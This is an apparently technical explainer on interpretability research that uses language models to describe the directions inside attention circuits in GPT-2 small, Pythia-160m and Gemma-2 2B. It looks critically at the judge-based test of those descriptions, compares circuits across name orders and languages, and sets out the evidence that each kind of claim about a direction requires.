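Steering requires a guess about what a direction means, whereas *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* uses language models to describe directions. It takes the signals that ACC++ traced on 100 IOI prompts (about 13,000 to 22,000 per model) and pairs each with the direction it matches on the other side of the attention score. It then searches 10,000 documents for the 40 token pairs that activate the two directions most strongly.

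A language model reads these 40 snippets and writes a short description. A second model then judges which of 20 of the top snippets and 20 random ones fit the description. A signal counts as interpretable if the judge accepts significantly more top snippets than random ones, after a correction that limits false positives to about 5% of the signals that pass.

| | GPT-2 small | Pythia-160m | Gemma-2 2B |
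|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable signals | 63% | 50% | 31% |
| Median accuracy of the judge | 70% | 65% | 60% |
| Median share of top snippets accepted | 85% | 85% | 80% |

Random guessing would be 50% accurate, and features from sparse autoencoders reached a median accuracy of 76% in earlier work with the same kind of test. The directions' scores are respectable because the directions come straight from the weights, while sparse autoencoders learn their features specifically to separate concepts.

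The standard for "interpretable" is fairly low, however. If the judge accepts 17 of the 20 top snippets and 8 of the 20 random ones, the description passes, because the probability of a difference at least that large by chance is about 0.004. But the description also fits 40% of the random snippets. Judging by the median figures, this is roughly typical for GPT-2 small, and for Gemma-2 2B the judge accepts more than half of the random snippets. Many descriptions are therefore probably too broad.

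The model that writes the descriptions is instructed to give no interpretation unless it is more than 90% certain, but it gave one for more than 99% of signals in each of the three models. So a plausible description is almost no evidence of what a signal means until the judge has tested it.

A description that passes the judge's evaluation still covers only the strongest activations, and the evaluation doesn't include changing the signal to see what happens. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* calls its interpretations "suggestive but not conclusive", which seems right.

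### The same heads with different signals

The descriptions suggest why head 9.9 receives different signals in the two name orders. When the correct name comes second, four heads mark it with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes the matching signal at the final token, so head 9.9 attends to the second name. The text that activates this signal most strongly includes code with paired labels such as "a1" and "a2", so the signal is not specific to people's names.

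When the correct name comes first, there is no corresponding signal for "first item". The descriptions are vaguer and refer to words that complete a sequence or repeat part of a parallel structure. This is hard to reconcile with a single direction whose two ends mean "first" and "second". Steering shows that head 9.9 can respond to both ends, but the traces suggest that the model may not use them equivalently. The comparison uses one representative prompt for each order, so it justifies further tests but does not refute the single-direction interpretation.

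Small changes in wording can also change what a head does. In Pythia-160m, head 4.5 has an additional role on the sentence "While Jack and Lewis were commuting to the station, Jack gave a snack to", which contains "to" twice. The head marks the second "to" as the one that introduces the recipient. It doesn't do this in a similar sentence about working at a store, where "to" appears only once.

The same paper translated IOI prompts into Spanish, French and Portuguese and traced 800 prompts in mGPT, a multilingual model. Most of the same heads and MLPs appeared in all four languages. When the comparison also included the singular directions, the circuits separated first by name order and then by language. The Spanish and Portuguese circuits overlapped the most.

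Average differences between circuits increased with the distance between the languages, with a correlation of 0.83 for syntax and 0.88 for ancestry. The correlations were similar in Gemma-2 2B. But four languages make only six pairs, which are not independent, and the other four measures of linguistic distance showed no significant correlation in Gemma. Some difference between the circuits is also unavoidable, because the early signals that identify words must respond to different words in each language.

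Finding the same head in two circuits doesn't show that it receives or sends the same signal in both. Kissane and colleagues examined the ten features most closely associated with each head in GPT-2 small and found that all ten seemed related in only 14 of the 144 heads. They estimate that about 90% of the heads do at least two jobs. An interpretation of a direction based on English IOI prompts therefore needs fresh tests on other wordings, languages and tasks.

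### Matching the wording to the evidence

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) distinguishes between controlling a concept and representing it. Steering shows that changing activations along a direction changes the model's behaviour. Saying that the model represents the concept along that direction means claiming that the direction is a variable in the model's own computation. Evidence for this claim would include the same effect on other kinds of text, little effect on unrelated behaviour, and interventions that combine with the rest of the computation as the interpretation predicts.

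Each of the following claims needs its own evidence. They run roughly from the easiest to establish to the hardest.

| Claim about a direction | Evidence it needs | Example in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| It couples to a downstream head | A composition score far above those of the upstream head's other components | 8.3.0 and head 9.9 |
| It can steer the head | Chosen values move the head's attention predictably, and control vectors of the same size don't | 8.10.1 and head 9.9, between two names |
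| It is needed for an effect | Removing it weakens the effect more than removing a matched direction does | 8.6.2, for a small part of the inhibition score |
| It suffices for an effect | The effect survives when the upstream heads write nothing else | The best component of each inhibition head, which together preserve a little under half of the score |
| It means something specific | A description predicts when the direction is active and what changing it does, on new text that separates the description from its rivals | Not yet shown for 8.10.1, because IOI prompts can't separate "first name" from "name before 'and'" |
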